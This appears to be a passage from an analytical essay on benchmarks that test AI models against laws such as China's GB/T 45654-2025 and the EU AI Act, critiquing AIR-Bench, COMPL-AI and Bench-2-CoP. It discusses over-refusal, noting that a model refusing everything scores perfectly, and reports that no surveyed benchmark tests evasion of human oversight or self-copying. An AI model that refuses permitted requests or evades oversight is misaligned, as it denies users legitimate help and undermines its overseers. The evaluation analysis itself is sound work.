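The standard avoids several of the errors above. It applies to the right party, since the scope clause of the 2024 version, in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, already covered service providers carrying out safety assessments. It concerns what the service says, which a tester can observe. It also limits unnecessary refusals by including questions that a service should answer, some of them about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A provider therefore can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject, whereas a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench.

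With 300 questions, a service can still pass by luck. The passing mark is 285 refusals, and a service that would refuse only 93% of all such questions would pass about one time in ten.

AIR-Bench can't replace the Chinese test, even for the categories that came from Chinese rules. Its prompts are in English, it has no set of questions that a model should answer, and it mostly tests models without the filters a provider would add. Claude 3 Sonnet's 89% on AIR-Bench therefore can't be compared directly with the Chinese pass mark of 95%.

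Passing the Chinese test is evidence that a model complies, but not necessarily that it is good. CSET described the standards as a response to leaders' concerns about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and found it unclear how far companies would follow them. Providers can also write their own question banks, which makes it easy to train a model on the test questions.

### COMPL-AI: from the AI Act's principles to a score

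*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) tests models against the EU AI Act. It starts with six ethical principles in recital 27, links each to technical requirements drawn from the Act, and uses existing benchmarks to measure those requirements. It runs up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models and averages the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Principle | Lowest score | Highest score |
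|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Privacy and data governance | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The sixth principle, human agency and oversight, has no score because Guldimann and colleagues found that it imposes no technical requirement on a model by itself. Leaving it unscored is more careful than treating a model's refusal as evidence of human oversight.

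Every model scored 1 on protecting users' privacy, but this is weak evidence of protection because the available tests couldn't detect any memorised personal data. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but the perfect scores still count in the overall average. Leaving out the two principles on which every model scored at least 0.96 lowers GPT-4 Turbo's average from 0.84 to 0.74 and Llama 2-7B's from 0.72 to 0.54, which widens the gap between them from 0.12 to 0.20.

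Some of the legal links are also doubtful. The framework derives a requirement of "corrigibility" from Article 7, which mentions whether an outcome is easy to correct or reverse. But Article 7 sets out what the European Commission must consider when it changes the list of high-risk uses, and it places no duty on a provider to build a corrigible model. Guldimann and colleagues found no way to measure this requirement, so the mistake doesn't affect the scores.

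The disclosure test is a better match. It gave each model 74 scenarios, some deliberately misleading, in which the model had to deny being human. Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. A model that claims to be human would work against that aim, though a provider could also comply by putting a clear notice on the screen.

The framework labels each requirement by the class of system it applies to, so a company can select the ones it needs. The overall score loses this distinction because it combines duties for high-risk systems with duties for general-purpose models. Guldimann and colleagues state that the results are not legally binding and that they did not intend to rank models. A company that uses the framework should therefore report the separate results and leave out the average.

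Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the testing. But the Act sets no pass mark, so a provider that tests thoroughly and records a poor result may still have met this duty.

### Bench-2-CoP: what existing benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked whether existing benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's general-purpose AI code. Without testing any models, they compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the code's list of 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias.

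Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, its kappa with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question can have several labels, so the percentages don't add up to 100. Only 31 questions concerned offensive hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

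The zeros are the strongest result, because labelling errors are unlikely to explain them, but they depend on which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. They list SecureBio's biology tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic reported using, but didn't include them in the six. They also acknowledge that companies commission more specialised evaluations, often in confidence. The study shows a gap in six widely known benchmarks, but other tests may cover these risks.

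The large numbers are less reliable. The study counts 115,700 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test that has only about 14,000. The higher figure matches the full public dataset, which includes 99,842 auxiliary training questions. These training questions make up about half of all the questions in the study. The study also counts a question as a test for falsehoods if a wrong answer would be false, which is true of almost any exam question.

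Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, as tests of a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully. This label looks plainly wrong, since a hard mathematics question doesn't test that tendency. The sample that the experts labelled included only 30 questions from this exam, so kappa for the whole sample could easily be high despite this problem.

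Prandi and colleagues sensibly conclude that regulators should ask for a "portfolio of evidence" that includes benchmark scores, red-teaming, monitoring of systems in use and mathematical checks of software. A portfolio would make it harder for a company to present thousands of easy questions about one risk as evidence on another.

### Testing the test

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Researchers have recently found that many AI benchmarks have weak construct validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

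Prandi and colleagues cite research which found that models often score well on safety benchmarks because they are larger or more capable in general, not because their developers made them safer. Caution can also inflate scores on a refusal test, because a model that refuses anything with an alarming word in it will do well without understanding the law.

Harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones can expose this. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* describes a test that pairs requests that only sound dangerous with ones that are. For instance, a model should answer a question about how to kill a computer process. Scale Labs uses the same idea in FORTRESS, a benchmark in which experts base adversarial prompts on US and international law and pair each one with a harmless prompt. Each prompt also has its own grading criteria, which leave more room for legal detail than one rule for a whole category.

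A legal benchmark needs pairs of prompts that differ in a legally important fact. For Article 22 of the GDPR, one prompt could ask a model to reject loan applicants automatically when no exception allows it. The other could ask for a recommendation to a loan officer who has real authority to disagree. A valid test would distinguish between the two, but AIR-Bench would score a helpful answer to either prompt 0. Changing only the applicant's name or writing style should not change the score.

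The grading also has to follow changes in the law. If a legislature repeals a duty, the expected answer should change even though the model hasn't. Unless each prompt has a clause and a date attached, the benchmark can't be updated reliably, because nobody can tell which prompts the repeal affects.

### What a benchmark report should state

A useful report lets readers trace a score back to a duty. The table shows what this would involve for two rules.

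| Item | China's refusal test | Accuracy of CV-sorting software in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Clause and version | GB/T 45654-2025, final text, with the risk from Annex A | Article 15 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 |
| Date of application | Since November 2025 | From December 2027 |
| Addressee | Provider of the public service | Provider of the software |
| Object of the test | The live service in Chinese, with its filters | The complete tool, with the employer's usual settings |
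| Expected result | Refuse one set of questions and answer the other | Accuracy appropriate to the tool's purpose |
| Check on the answer key | Independent Chinese lawyers | Recruiters and an employment lawyer |
| Result | Refusal rates for both sets, with margins of error | Error rates overall and for each group, with margins of error |
| Duties outside the test | Training data, handling of complaints | Logs, oversight, documentation |

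The report should publish the prompts and grading instructions where it is safe to do so, and identify any model that did the grading. If it covers several jurisdictions, it should give a separate result for each and explain where their rules conflict. It should also give a separate result for any company policy it covers.

If a model refuses 71% of the prompts in AIR-Bench, the conclusion can state that refusal rate. Calling the model "71% compliant with the AI Act" would require evidence, which AIR-Bench doesn't provide, that every prompt calls for a refusal, that the prompts cover all the relevant duties and that each duty deserves equal weight.

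### Duties that need documents, audits or records

Even a valid benchmark covers only the duties that show up in a system's behaviour. For most other duties, an assessor has to look at what the company wrote down and what its staff did.

| Duty | Main evidence | What a benchmark can add |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for a high-risk system in the EU | The documents, compared with the actual system | Test results to include in them |
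| Keeping logs of a high-risk system | A sample of logs and the settings for deleting them | Nothing |
| Human oversight in the EU | Staff training, authority to intervene and records of decisions | Error rates that overseers should know about |
| Giving reasons for refusing a loan in the United States | Notices, compared with the files behind them | Whether the model's stated reasons match what changed its answer |
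| Assessing effects on personal information in China | The report and proof that it came before the processing | Error rates for the risk assessment |
| Following a published safety framework in California | The framework and internal records of tests and decisions | Results on dangerous capabilities |
| Reporting serious incidents | Incident records with the times of discovery and reporting | Very little |

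Guldimann and colleagues allow for some of this by including forms in their framework, where a provider gives a general description of the model and details of the energy used in training. This is better than inventing a prompt for every duty, although someone still has to check that the answers are true.

To assess human oversight, an auditor could pick 50 rejected loan applications at random and check how long the loan officer spent on each, what information the officer had, and whether the officer ever overruled the software. An officer who accepted all 50 recommendations within a few minutes probably wasn't reviewing them, however well the software performed in a test.
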